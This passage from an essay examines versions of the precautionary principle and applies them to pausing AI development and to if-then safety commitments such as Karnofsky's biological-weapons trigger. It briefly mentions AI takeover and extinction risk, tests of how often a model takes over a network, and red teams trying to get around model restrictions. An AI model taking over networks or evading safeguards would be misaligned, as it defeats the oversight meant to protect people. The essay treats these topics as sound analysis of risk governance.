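Boyer-Kassem illustrates the trade-off condition with a gamble that has four equally likely outcomes: +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average result by 0.5. Moving ten points from −10 to −5 raises it by the same amount, so the two changes cancel out.

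Roughly, the contradiction arises because the trade-off condition implies that some pair of acts has exactly equal value even though one is noticeably less likely to kill. Under the precautionary rule, the safer act is better, so the two can't have equal value. Peterson concluded that the precautionary rule was the condition to reject.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but would rather give up the trade-off condition. Peterson introduced the condition for this theorem, and it isn't part of standard decision theory. It also contradicts what Peterson himself described as the intuition behind precaution, that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them however large the benefit of taking the risk. Anyone who believes this already rejects the trade-off condition and so learns nothing new from the theorem.

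This reply is sound, but it commits her to refusing every benefit, however large, that comes with a non-negligible increase in the chance of a fatal outcome. Many people might accept that if "fatal" means the extinction of humanity, but hardly anyone accepts it for a single death. People drive to the cinema, for example, even though they could die in a crash on the way.

Boyer-Kassem also criticises the precautionary rule in Peterson's theorem, which compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first repair could kill the team in eight different accidents, each with a 6% chance, and the second in only one, with a 20% chance. The first repair is fatal 48% of the time and the second 20%, so any sensible precautionary rule would favour the second. Peterson's rule favours the first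 because it compares 6% with 20%.

That is a serious defect. Boyer-Kassem conjectures that a rule without it would be coherent, but it is not clear why. A rule that added up all the chances of death would still require the chooser to prefer the noticeably safer of two acts, and the trade-off condition would still imply that in some such cases the two acts are equally good. The case against the theorem therefore depends mainly on rejecting the trade-off condition.

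His remaining objection is that the theorem's scope is limited. Peterson assumes that the chooser can list all the possible outcomes, but some authors think precaution matters most when nobody can. For example, before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, nobody had listed a hole in the ozone layer as a possible outcome of using them.

Even if Peterson is right, his result differs from Sunstein's. The rule in Peterson's theorem picks whichever of two acts is less likely to be fatal. Critics can call that choice irrational, but the rule still permits one of the acts.

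### More evidence, or a minimum probability

One way to repair the principle is to require evidence of harm well above mere possibility. That would exclude Manson's dictatorship scenario, and perhaps the disputed link between regulatory spending and deaths. It would still include the deaths of patients waiting for a drug and the harm from coal that replaces nuclear power, because the evidence for both is good. The principle would then forbid every option in fewer cases, but it would still do so in some.

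But if the standard is too high, the rule is no longer precautionary. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, an engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) argues that rules for AI should respond to evidence of harm, not speculation, and that governments should build the technical capacity to detect harm early and intervene quickly. The engineer also accepts preventive action against failures that have "a credible technical basis". This is a reasonable policy for harms that start small and can be reversed. It is much less reassuring about extinction, which would leave nobody to intervene. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) takes the opposite view in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, where he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

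Another repair is to set a de minimis level, a probability below which people may ignore a harm. Peterson's rule includes one. *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform* (2025) collects some cases that show how difficult it is to choose the number. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly decided that work on the atomic bomb should continue only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. His colleague Hans Bethe later denied that there had been any such threshold, saying that ignition was impossible.

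When people worried decades later that a new particle collider in New York might destroy the Earth, physicists tried to reassure them by putting the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million. Adrian Kent, another physicist, objected that with a world population of six billion, a probability that high would mean 120 expected deaths. He calculated that the standards used for ordinary radiation would require a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Compton's reported threshold is about three billion times higher, although it applied to a single event rather than a year.

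Kent's calculation also shows that a sensible de minimis level can't be the same for every harm. A one-in-a-million chance of a broken leg is negligible, but the same chance of extinction may not be. Small risks can accumulate too. A thousand training runs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, together have about a one-in-a-thousand chance. A developer who checked each run separately against the de minimis level would find every one below it, even if the combined risk was above it.

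A de minimis level therefore helps exclude far-fetched scenarios, but only if someone can estimate their probability. It doesn't help when the probabilities of harm from acting and from not acting are both well above that level.

### A rule that does not condemn its own remedy

In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) restated his objection that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". Steel turned this objection into a test. His consistency condition says that a version of the principle cannot be used to justify a precaution if it also recommends against that precaution under the same standards of harm and evidence.

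One version that Steel considered would restrict an activity if it could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Greenhouse gas emissions meet that condition. A carbon tax might slow the economy, but a slower economy is not a catastrophe by the same standard, and Manson's route from there to dictatorship has no comparable mechanism behind it. This version would therefore allow the tax. It might not allow a ban on nuclear power if the country would replace the reactors with coal and so add to global warming. Officials would then have to look for another remedy, such as stronger containment buildings or a slower closure that gives other energy sources time to replace the reactors.

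This test answers Sunstein's logical point, because a version of the precautionary principle that passes it cannot both require and forbid the same measure. The test also makes people look at the dangers of the remedy, as Sunstein wanted when he called for a wider view of risk.

But the condition doesn't guarantee that any remedy will pass. If none does, drafters must raise the standard of evidence or count only graver harms, and they may disagree about which to change. Suppose the evidence is strong for a moderate harm from regulating and weak for a very grave harm from not regulating. A drafter who raises the standard of evidence will leave the activity alone, while one who counts only the gravest harms will restrict it, even though both versions are consistent.

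### A burden of proof that someone can meet

The American law professor Noah Sachs defends the strong principle. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defines it as a presumption in favour of regulating an activity or product that poses a serious threat, even when the science is uncertain. The proponent of the activity has the burden of overcoming that presumption. The principle looks like a prohibition in Sunstein's account, but in Sachs's a company can meet that burden with evidence.

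He argues that strong precaution already operates in American law. One of his many examples is that a company may not sell a new drug until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration. Sunstein used the same system as an example of paralysis, because people die when approval is slow. Approval may well be too slow, but the agency isn't paralysed, since it regularly approves some drugs and rejects others. Sunstein's example is therefore better evidence that a burden of proof can be too heavy than that it makes decisions impossible.

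Sachs's main case study is the law on industrial chemicals as it stood in 2011, which instead required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. The law also did not require routine risk assessments. As a result, basic toxicity data were missing for most of the chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging.

Sachs also concedes that nobody should apply the strong principle dogmatically to every risk. This helps him answer Sunstein, whose argument depends on applying it to everything, including regulation itself. But it also means that legislators must choose where to put the burden, and they can't do that sensibly without considering a restriction's downsides.

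### Does a repaired principle become cost-benefit analysis?

Clarke thinks that defenders of precaution face a dilemma. Weak versions of the principle may be suitable for regulation, but they add nothing important to cost-benefit analysis. Strong versions differ from it but are paradoxical. He considers treating the principle as a form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This removes the paradox, but he objects that it covers far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution have in mind. Sunstein similarly allows that an amended principle might avoid paralysis, but thinks it would increasingly resemble weighing benefits against costs.

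Clarke applies the same reasoning to burdens of proof. He counts a rule as a weak version of the principle if a company only has to show that its product's expected benefits exceed the costs, and as a strong version if the company has to show that there isn't any risk of serious harm. Sachs says that his framework could include a cost-benefit test, so Clarke could reply that Sachs has defended the strong principle only by weakening it.

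Clarke's point has some force, because every repair so far requires somebody to compare dangers. But a burden of proof differs in practice from ordinary cost-benefit analysis when evidence is missing. An untested chemical stays on sale if the regulator must show that its costs exceed its benefits, but not if the manufacturer must show that its benefits exceed its costs. This difference matters because the precautionary principle was supposed to address situations where evidence is missing.

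### The costs of pausing AI

A pause in AI development looks like an ideal example for Sunstein's argument. Advanced AI carries a plausible risk of extinction, so the strong principle forbids developing it. But advanced AI might also cure diseases, so a pause could deprive patients of cures, as a slow drug regulator does. Some people also fear that a pause would never end. If either harm is plausible, the strong principle forbids the pause as well.

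In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues against pausing AI development. The post attributes AI progress to growing investment and Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing power. Investment depends on momentum, and if a pause broke that momentum, restarting would be hard. A pause therefore "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little funding or interest. The writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

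The researcher Katja Grace had taken the other side three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), which calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" beside those of underregulating it. She also thinks there is little risk that a pause would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who won't let her put it out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it.

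As a rough calculation, suppose, very generously to opponents of a pause, that safe superintelligence would immediately end all deaths from disease and old age. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Counting only people alive today, a one-year pause would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point, or less. On these assumptions, Grace is right that the errors are far from equal, as long as the pause ends on time and reduces the risk even a little.

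A permanent pause is different, because everyone alive today would then die without the cures. Suppose a year's pause would cut Irving's 50% to 40%, but there is a probability *q* that the pause never ends. The share of people who can expect to benefit from safe superintelligence is then (1 − *q*) × 0.6 × 0.9925, compared with 0.5 if there is no pause. The pause is therefore better for people now alive only if *q* is below about 16%.

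So Grace's confidence that development would restart matters a great deal to her argument, at least if only living people count. If future generations count too, her argument is much stronger, because extinction would prevent them from existing and a permanent pause would not.

Neither author offers much evidence about how likely a restart is. Grace is probably right that people would still want the technology, but they might not be able to finance it. However, wolajacy accepts that Moore's law works in the long run. If computing power keeps getting cheaper, each attempt to restart would cost less than the last, which suggests a delay of years or decades more than "never".

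Neither author is paralysed, because both compare the two dangers. Whether a precautionary principle leads to paralysis here depends on which version is used:

| Version | What it implies for AI development and a pause | Paralysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe principle | Forbids both, since a story about disaster exists for each | Yes |
| Sunstein's strong version | Forbids both, if extinction and a permanent halt are both plausible | Yes |
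| Rio's Principle 15 | Rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delaying cost-effective measures, without settling whether a pause is one | No, but it leaves the choice open |
| Peterson's rule | Favours whichever option is less likely to be fatal, if the fatal outcomes are equally bad | No, but it may not apply |
| Steel's consistency condition | Allows a pause only if the pause does not meet the standard of harm and evidence used against AI | No, but every remedy may fail |
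| Sachs's burden of proof | Stops development until the developer meets a stated standard | No |

Peterson's rule may not apply because the two sides disagree about what counts as fatal. Someone who prefers a moderate risk of extinction to a permanent halt might call both outcomes fatal but would not necessarily call them equally bad, and the rule applies only when they are equally bad.

Under Steel's condition, whether a precautionary rule can consistently recommend a pause depends partly on how the pause would end. An indefinite halt with no conditions for restarting is open to the objection that it may become permanent. A six-month pause with a stated exit is less open to that objection, although wolajacy would reply that even a short interruption could frighten investors.

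The most important part of a burden of proof is the standard developers must meet. If no developer could ever meet the pause letter's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the result would be a permanent ban. Every laboratory would know exactly what to do under such a ban, so it would not be paralysis, but it would bring about the outcome that opponents of a pause fear most. A standard that developers could meet within a few years would avoid that outcome but allow more risk.

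## How strong should a precautionary response be?

Precautionary responses range from a permanent ban to a standard that allows some risk, and a developer or government has to choose one whose drawbacks are proportionate to the threat. Some philosophers have looked for a formula for picking the right option from a table of outcomes. Others have proposed tests for people to apply case by case.

### Maximin and its conditions

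The best-known formula is maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. It suits precaution because it requires only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, not their probabilities.

Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the other yields 15 and 5. Maximin picks the first option, which gives up 8 points in one scenario to gain 1 in the other. If the first scenario has a probability of 99%, the cautious option averages 6.99 and the other 14.9. The cautious choice would make sense if something terrible happened below 6, for example if a company ran out of cash.

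The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that maximin is a plausible precautionary principle only under four conditions, drawing on criteria from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
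4. The outcomes are "realistic" in some adequate sense.

Gardiner's everyday example is home insurance. A family has only a rough idea of how likely a fire is. It would hardly notice the premium, but it could not recover from losing the house. He thinks the rule also fits climate change, and that people who argue about climate precautions really disagree about whether its conditions hold.

### Does advanced AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

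The first condition holds for the worst harms from AI, because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the chance of extinction. It holds less clearly for narrower harms, because a testing firm can at least measure how often a model takes over a network. People who trust a high estimate, such as Irving's 50%, hardly need maximin, because a 50% chance that everyone dies would justify drastic measures under almost any rule.

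The fourth condition is the least controversial in principle. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution. Break-ins with a model's help clearly qualify, but researchers disagree about extinction, and Gardiner's wording provides no way to settle the disagreement. David Resnik, another philosopher, lists criteria for a plausible threat, including coherence, explanatory power, precedent and analogy with known cases. He adds that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. Extinction caused by AI has no precedent, so the case for its plausibility must rest on the other criteria.

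Nearly everyone finds extinction unacceptable, which seems to satisfy the third condition. But the minimum that maximin guarantees must also be acceptable. The opponent of a pause in the last section, wolajacy, considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. For someone with that view, a permanent ban does not guarantee an acceptable outcome.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss deciding which risks are unacceptable by asking whether the people exposed have consented, rather than by comparing the size of the losses. A man may play Russian roulette with his own life if he thinks the prize is worth it, but not with somebody else's, however small the chance of death and however large the prize. Most people whom a frontier model could harm have not agreed to the risk. But patients have not agreed to wait longer for a cure either, although delaying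 a cure is arguably different from putting someone in danger.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Clarke lists AI among the fields whose new technologies "may improve our lives dramatically", and few people are indifferent to that prospect. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with life as it is, but for a patient with an untreatable cancer, the minimum that a long pause guarantees is an early death. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar acknowledge that a desire for security can be a self-indulgence that only wealthy societies can afford.

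The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. The patient could then value a cure enormously and still agree that no number of cures would make up for extinction. This interpretation is more persuasive, but Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved several results that show how hard it is to make a precautionary rule consistent with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Anyone who adopts Aldred's interpretation may therefore have to accept very large sacrifices for small reductions in the risk.

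Milder measures meet the second of Gardiner's conditions more easily. Most users would never notice a filter on questions about growing viruses, and a three-month delay would postpone a cure by only three months. The conditions might therefore justify a filter or a delay even if they do not justify a permanent ban. But a mild measure may not guarantee any minimum, because a determined user could get around the filter.

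### Two cautious rules and a dying lake

Minimax regret, an alternative to maximin, also works without probabilities. It selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, lists both among the conservative rules of choice, but they can lead to opposite choices.

Hansson's example is a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Some scientists think only adding iron acetate would save it. Others think it will recover by itself. A third group thinks it will die either way. Iron acetate would also harm land animals that drink from the lake, which would be less serious than the lake's death. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The regret for each outcome, in brackets, is how much worse it is than the best outcome possible if the same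 scientists are right.

| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 (0) | −5 (5) | −17 (5) | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 (7) | 0 (0) | −12 (0) | −12 | 7 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Minimax regret recommends the treatment, because a regret of 5 is smaller than a regret of 7. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the first outcome as 5, but its own regret figures require −5.)

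Hansson preferred maximin. He argued that taking precautions means avoiding the worst cases, and the worst case here is a dead lake surrounded by poisoned animals. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret, partly because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. It can also justify a precaution that may not work, if the damage from doing without it would be large enough.

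Their last point matters more than the particular numbers. Let *d* be the damage from losing the lake and *c* the smaller cost of treating it. The largest regret is *c* for treating the lake and *d* − *c* for leaving it alone, so treatment is the minimax regret choice whenever *c* is less than half of *d*. Treatment is never the maximin choice, however small *c* is, because its worst outcome is paying for the treatment and losing the lake anyway, which is worse than only losing the lake.

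A pause in AI development has the same structure if some people think it would prevent a catastrophe, some think no catastrophe is coming, and some think the catastrophe would happen anyway. The worst outcome is to make the sacrifices a pause requires and suffer the catastrophe too, so maximin favors not pausing. If the catastrophe is so complete that the earlier sacrifices no longer matter, the worst outcomes of pausing and not pausing are equally bad, and maximin favors neither option. Maximin therefore supports a pause only if people can dismiss the possibility that the pause would fail, even though it sounds like the natural argument for one.

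Minimax regret handles this case better, but it has a well-known defect. Suppose somebody proposes dredging the lake, which would harm wildlife by 8 and save the lake only if the third group of scientists is right. The outcomes of dredging are then −20, −8 and −8. Because dredging would have been the best choice in the last column, the regret there rises to 9 for the treatment and 4 for doing nothing. The largest regrets are now 9 for the treatment, 7 for doing nothing and 15 for dredging. Adding dredging to the options therefore switches the rule's choice from the treatment to doing nothing, even though the rule also rejects dredging. A government that used the rule to choose between a pause and no pause could reverse its decision after hearing a proposal that it had no intention of adopting.

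Minimax regret also requires putting a number on how much worse one outcome is than another, whereas maximin requires only a ranking. This is a serious problem when the outcomes include extinction and a permanent loss of cures. Chisholm and Clarke partly avoid this problem by advising a search for "dual purpose" policies, which bring benefits even if they fail in their main purpose. For example, security that stops thieves from copying a model's weights also protects the developer's trade secrets, so the developer has little to regret if the model proves harmless.

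### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a compromise between considering only the worst case and averaging over all cases. Bad outcomes count for more than their probability alone would imply, but good outcomes still count. In her example of a cautious person, the probability of doing better than the worst outcome is squared, so a 90% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.81.

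To apply this to AI, suppose, using invented numbers, that fast development has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then be worth 100, while slower development has a 96% chance and would then be worth 90. A catastrophe is worth 0 either way. Fast development has the higher ordinary average, 90 to 86.4, but slower development scores higher on Buchak's calculation, about 82.9 to 81. If going slowly reduced the value of success to 80, its score would fall to about 73.7 and the cautious person would choose fast development. Maximin ranks the options equally in every case, since the worst outcome is always 0.

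Squaring the probability is only one possible degree of caution, and Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ widely in how cautious they are. She argues, however, that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She has in mind climate policies that affect future generations, but the heads of AI companies also take risks on behalf of strangers.

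The main limitation of her method is that it needs probabilities. It can show that a small reduction in danger is worth a moderate sacrifice, but only after someone has defended the figures of 90% and 96%, or at least a range around them. Someone also has to decide how cautious a reasonable person could be.

### Reasonable and efficient measures

*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues against a single formula for precaution because no one decision rule captures all the precautionary practices used in navigation. Resnik's version of the principle is closer to this view. It says that people should take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate plausible and serious threats. His criteria for a reasonable measure are that it is effective, proportional to the threat, realistic, cost-effective and consistent with how people treat other threats. Resnik does not consider this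 list complete or require a measure to meet every criterion.

The items can also conflict. A developer might find that a cheap filter stops 80% of dangerous requests and an expensive one stops 99%. The expensive filter is more effective, but the cheap one may be more cost-effective, and Resnik leaves the choice to the people who know the situation. That is sensible advice for a conscientious official, but it also lets a developer that prefers the cheap filter call its choice reasonable.

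Steel's account of proportionality is stricter. It combines the consistency condition from the last section with an efficiency condition, which favors the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. He proposes that drafters first choose a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They then choose the least demanding standard of evidence under which the rule does not also prohibit the precaution it recommends.

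Suppose the target is that a model should not help an amateur make a biological weapon. If a filter and a cancelled release would both meet the target, efficiency requires the filter because it costs less. If the filter lets too many dangerous requests through, its lower cost is irrelevant. This test prevents a developer from doing too little to save money and a regulator from banning a product to look tough. But the drafters need to know whether the filter works, which brings back the conflict between evidence and remedy that Turner and Hartzell describe. Efficiency also doesn't determine the safety target, which largely decides how strong the response will be.

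Governments face the same problem of choosing a target. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which guides the European Union's use of precaution, treats the acceptable level of risk as a political decision. Once politicians have chosen a level of protection, any precautionary measure should be:

- proportional to that level;
- non-discriminatory, so that it treats comparable situations alike;
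- consistent with similar measures already in force;
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
- subject to review as new scientific data appear;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, presents the first five of these criteria as general principles of risk management that still apply when officials invoke precaution. Under the European Commission's approach, officials may fund a research project, issue a recommendation, pass a binding law or decide not to act. A total ban is sometimes disproportionate, but it can also be the only possible response. When officials weigh costs and benefits, they should put protecting health before economic considerations.

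Under the criterion on review, a measure should last as long as the evidence is incomplete and the risk is still too high for society to accept, and officials should re-examine it periodically. Its end therefore depends on what scientists learn. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter instead called for a pause of at least six months. A measure without a fixed end could last for decades if nobody did the research, so it matters who has to produce the evidence.

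European lawmakers have not followed this guidance reliably. In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*, Garnett and Parsons (2017) examined 15 pieces of legislation and judicial decisions. They found that lawmakers had applied the criteria inconsistently, and that the amount of uncertainty or severity of hazard needed to justify precaution was poorly defined. Judges were more consistent and generally required plausible evidence of a hazard. The sample is small, but this difference is what one would expect if loose wording becomes usable mainly when a court interprets it.

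### What is precaution worth?

All these proposals assume that a precaution's drawbacks can be too great. The Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe makes this central to his account. In *Precautionary Principle* (2020), he argues that a lack of precaution has a moral downside because it exposes people to risks that nobody has shown to be acceptable. Precaution has drawbacks too, as Sunstein also argued. A defensible principle has to balance the two and say which drawbacks are worth accepting.

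Delaying the decision to learn more is also an option to weigh, though the tables above leave it out. It is often the obvious choice for a developer with an untested model. But waiting has downsides too, and further tests are worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the decision. A three-month study might be worth the delay if a bad result would lead the developer to cancel the release, but it wastes three months if the developer would release the model whatever the study found.

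Munthe rejects absolute prohibitions and wants a principle under which the reasons for precaution become stronger by degrees. The German philosopher Hans Jonas had proposed a ban on risking the extermination of humanity, however unlikely. Munthe objects that this ban, like the catastrophe principle in the last section, rules out every option and so leaves no way to compare them. This seems right, because even a person who fears extinction above all else needs to know which option makes it less likely. But Munthe does not provide a scale, and he acknowledges that the question of how long to wait for better information is especially pressing in cases of existential risk.

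### Who decides how much is enough?

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) offers a procedure, rather than a scale, for choosing a proportionate response. The book is mainly about protecting beings that may be able to suffer, such as unresponsive patients, crabs and perhaps future AI systems. But his tests for proportionality apply equally well to other threats, and he illustrates them with examples from the COVID-19 pandemic.

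He would give the decision to a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens, who put each option through four tests. They first discard options that violate absolute human rights or depart too far from shared values. They then ask whether an option does enough, meaning that it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, where no option can do that, reduces it as much as any permissible option can. Next, they check that it imposes no costs beyond those reasonably necessary to do enough. In 2018, for example, the European Union banned three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies but did not ban all synthetic pesticides.

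The last test is consistency, which also applies to the new risks that the response creates. During the pandemic, some researchers argued that precaution required governments to keep schools open, because closing them could cause catastrophic harm to children. Birch advises the panel to look first for a response that is proportionate to both risks. If there isn't one, the panel has to judge which risk is worse. The British government kept schools open during the November 2020 lockdown and closed them in January 2021, when a new variant was spreading. Unlike the European Commission, Birch does not treat consistency with past policy as a basic requirement, since new evidence may be a good reason to change it.

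Experts estimate how far each option would reduce the risk and how confident they are, and the citizens decide how much risk to accept. Birch argues that ethicists and scientists have no special authority over that question, and the same argument applies to an AI company's safety team. He recognises that the head of a technology start-up may not have time to convene a panel, and suggests that they ask whether they could justify the decision to one. He calls this a "poor substitute", which is a fair description because they would have to imagine the panel's answers themselves.

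A panel also needs specific options. In Britain's citizens' assembly on climate change, 99% of members supported "forests and better forest management". All the political parties favoured forests too, but their proposals ranged from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year. A panel that endorsed "responsible AI development" would give developers just as little guidance.

If no option reduces the risk of extinction to an acceptable level, Birch's second test requires the panel to choose among the permissible options that reduce it most, even if a less expensive option reduces it only slightly less. The panel can avoid an extreme result by calling a somewhat higher risk acceptable, or by finding that the strongest measure creates a danger of its own. Both depend mostly on the citizens' judgement. Tomasz Żuradzki, another philosopher, has asked for a clearer distinction between the forms of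 risk aversion that panels might adopt, because they lead to different policies. Hansson's lake example supports his point, since two panel members who both insist on caution could vote for opposite measures if one followed maximin and the other minimax regret.

### A graded response

Above all, these proposals share a preference for responses that become stronger as the threat or the evidence does. The economist Alan Randall expresses the idea as a template: if there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, use a remedy more potent than R. A developer of frontier models could use four steps.

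| Response | What it costs | What danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Time and money | All of it, until somebody acts on the results |
| Restricted access | Some people lose a useful tool | Misuse by approved customers, and theft of the weights |
| No release | All customers lose the tool, and the developer loses sales | Theft, and harm from the developer's own use of the model |
| No training | Nobody gets the new model's benefits, including for safety research | Models that already exist |

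Suppose an early test gives weak evidence that a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Randall wants remedies to produce evidence as well as protect people, and he would require less evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more. A slight suspicion therefore justifies more testing. If the tests confirm the danger, the developer could restrict access to biologists whose identity it has checked. Under Steel's efficiency condition, it should stop there if that meets the safety target. If approved users can still pass on dangerous instructions, it should withhold the model.

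But the steps address different dangers, so a developer may have to skip some of them to avoid wasting months on measures that could not work. If the main worry is that thieves will copy the weights, restricting customers' access does little, and they may steal even an unreleased model. The developer would need better security or, if no available security is good enough, would have to refrain from training the model. Cancelling the release also does not remove dangers that come from the developer's own use of the model.

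A developer can also start too late. Birch proposes a "run-ahead principle" for AI systems that might be able to suffer, under which regulation should stay ahead of what current technology warrants and take account of credible future risks. The same reasoning supports preparing the next precautions before a model needs them, since building strong security may take longer than training the next model. Preparing early means more wasted effort if the expected danger never appears.

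The steps must also include relaxing a measure when the evidence is reassuring, in line with the European Commission's criterion of review. Withholding a model makes such evidence harder to collect, because outside users can't reveal how it behaves in ordinary work. The developer would have to arrange tests to collect it, or the restriction might last only because nobody had looked for evidence that it could be relaxed.

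A four-step scale is still crude. Klein (2017), in *Precaution, proportionality and proper commitments*, expects laws based on the precautionary principle to be less fine-grained than proportionality seems to demand. Two models with quite different risks may fall on the same step, and one may then face restrictions that are too strict or too lax. More steps would reduce this mismatch but create more boundaries to argue about. Anthropic's safety levels, which require stronger safeguards for more capable models, involve the same compromise.

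The order of the steps also doesn't determine when to move from one to the next. Two developers could have the same test results and the same four responses to choose from, and one might restrict access while the other cancels the release, because the first accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly outbreak and the second accepts only one in a million.

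## How do if-then commitments turn caution into rules for AI developers?

Even if those two developers never agree on how much risk is acceptable, each could make an if-then commitment before running any tests, stating which result would make it restrict access and which would make it cancel the release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute.

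To make an if-then commitment, a developer first names a capability that would make a model dangerous. It then finds tests that give early warning of that capability and lists the safeguards that a model with the capability would need. If the tests give a warning before the safeguards are ready, the developer delays the release, or stops training, until they are.

Karnofsky thought that people who disagree about the danger could still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects models to help terrorists within a year would expect the rule to produce safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they never will would expect it to require little more than testing. This gives the rule an advantage over a call for an immediate pause, which the second person has no reason to support, but both still have to trust the tests.

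### The weapons adviser

Karnofsky's main example is chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one that could kill on a large scale, and fewer still would want to. Many more people could try if a model could coach beginners as an expert would, for instance by looking at photographs of their work and finding mistakes.

The trigger is the ability to give a person without deep expertise a substantial chance (above 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. Karnofsky left open how much damage is catastrophic, but mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

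Ideally, beginners would try to make a weapon with the model's help while a control group tried with only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so the Carnegie Endowment primer describes substitutes. Volunteers could do laboratory work of similar difficulty with a germ that does not spread between people. A human expert could stand in for a future model and advise beginners by text message, which would show where advice helps most. Testers could then use the transcripts to write questions for a quick automated test. The cheapest substitute is to give the model a simple exam in biology and chemistry, and most testing in 2024 was of this kind.

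An exam is mainly useful for reassuring a developer, because a model that fails is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but one that passes may still be useless in a laboratory. Even a failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, since different prompts or extra tools might bring out an ability they missed. A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model has memorised similar questions from the web. Karnofsky therefore suggested leaving a buffer, with developers acting when tests suggest that the capability is near. Google has a trigger of this type, and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed its "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks in 2025, as Tech Policy Press reported in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*.

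A model that reaches the trigger needs two safeguards. The developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting the advice, and may store its weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both are necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A "red team" of testers tries to get around the restrictions on users and approves them only if it fails. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even keep it.

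The example answers most of the seven specification questions:

| Question | Answer in Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Harm | A catastrophic chemical or biological attack by someone who lacks the expertise to carry it out alone |
| Evidence | Tests suggest that the model gives such a person a better than 10% chance of success, or soon will |
| Response | Strong protection against misuse and theft, or else no release and no storage |
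| Force | Mandatory in its wording, but binding on a developer only if it adopts the rule or a regulator imposes it |
| Judge | Not settled; Karnofsky hoped that outside auditors and regulators would take on the role |
| Timing | Safeguards before release or storage; no timetable for tests |
| Exit | A delay ends when the safeguards are ready; no condition for removing the safeguards |

The gap on timing is the easiest to exploit, because a developer could test a model early, keep improving it and release it without another test. Karnofsky meant the example as an illustration and treated enforcement as a separate problem, which is why the rule names no judge. But a developer that copied the rule would have to specify both when to test and who judges the results before anyone could hold it to the commitment.

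Only some harmful abilities need a rule this elaborate. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for abilities that might emerge fairly soon, require safeguards that are hard to prepare, and could do enormous damage. He had in mind a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. Skill at fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents. His six candidates were two kinds of help with chemical and biological weapons, two kinds of help with cyberattacks, much cheaper mass persuasion, and the automation of AI research.

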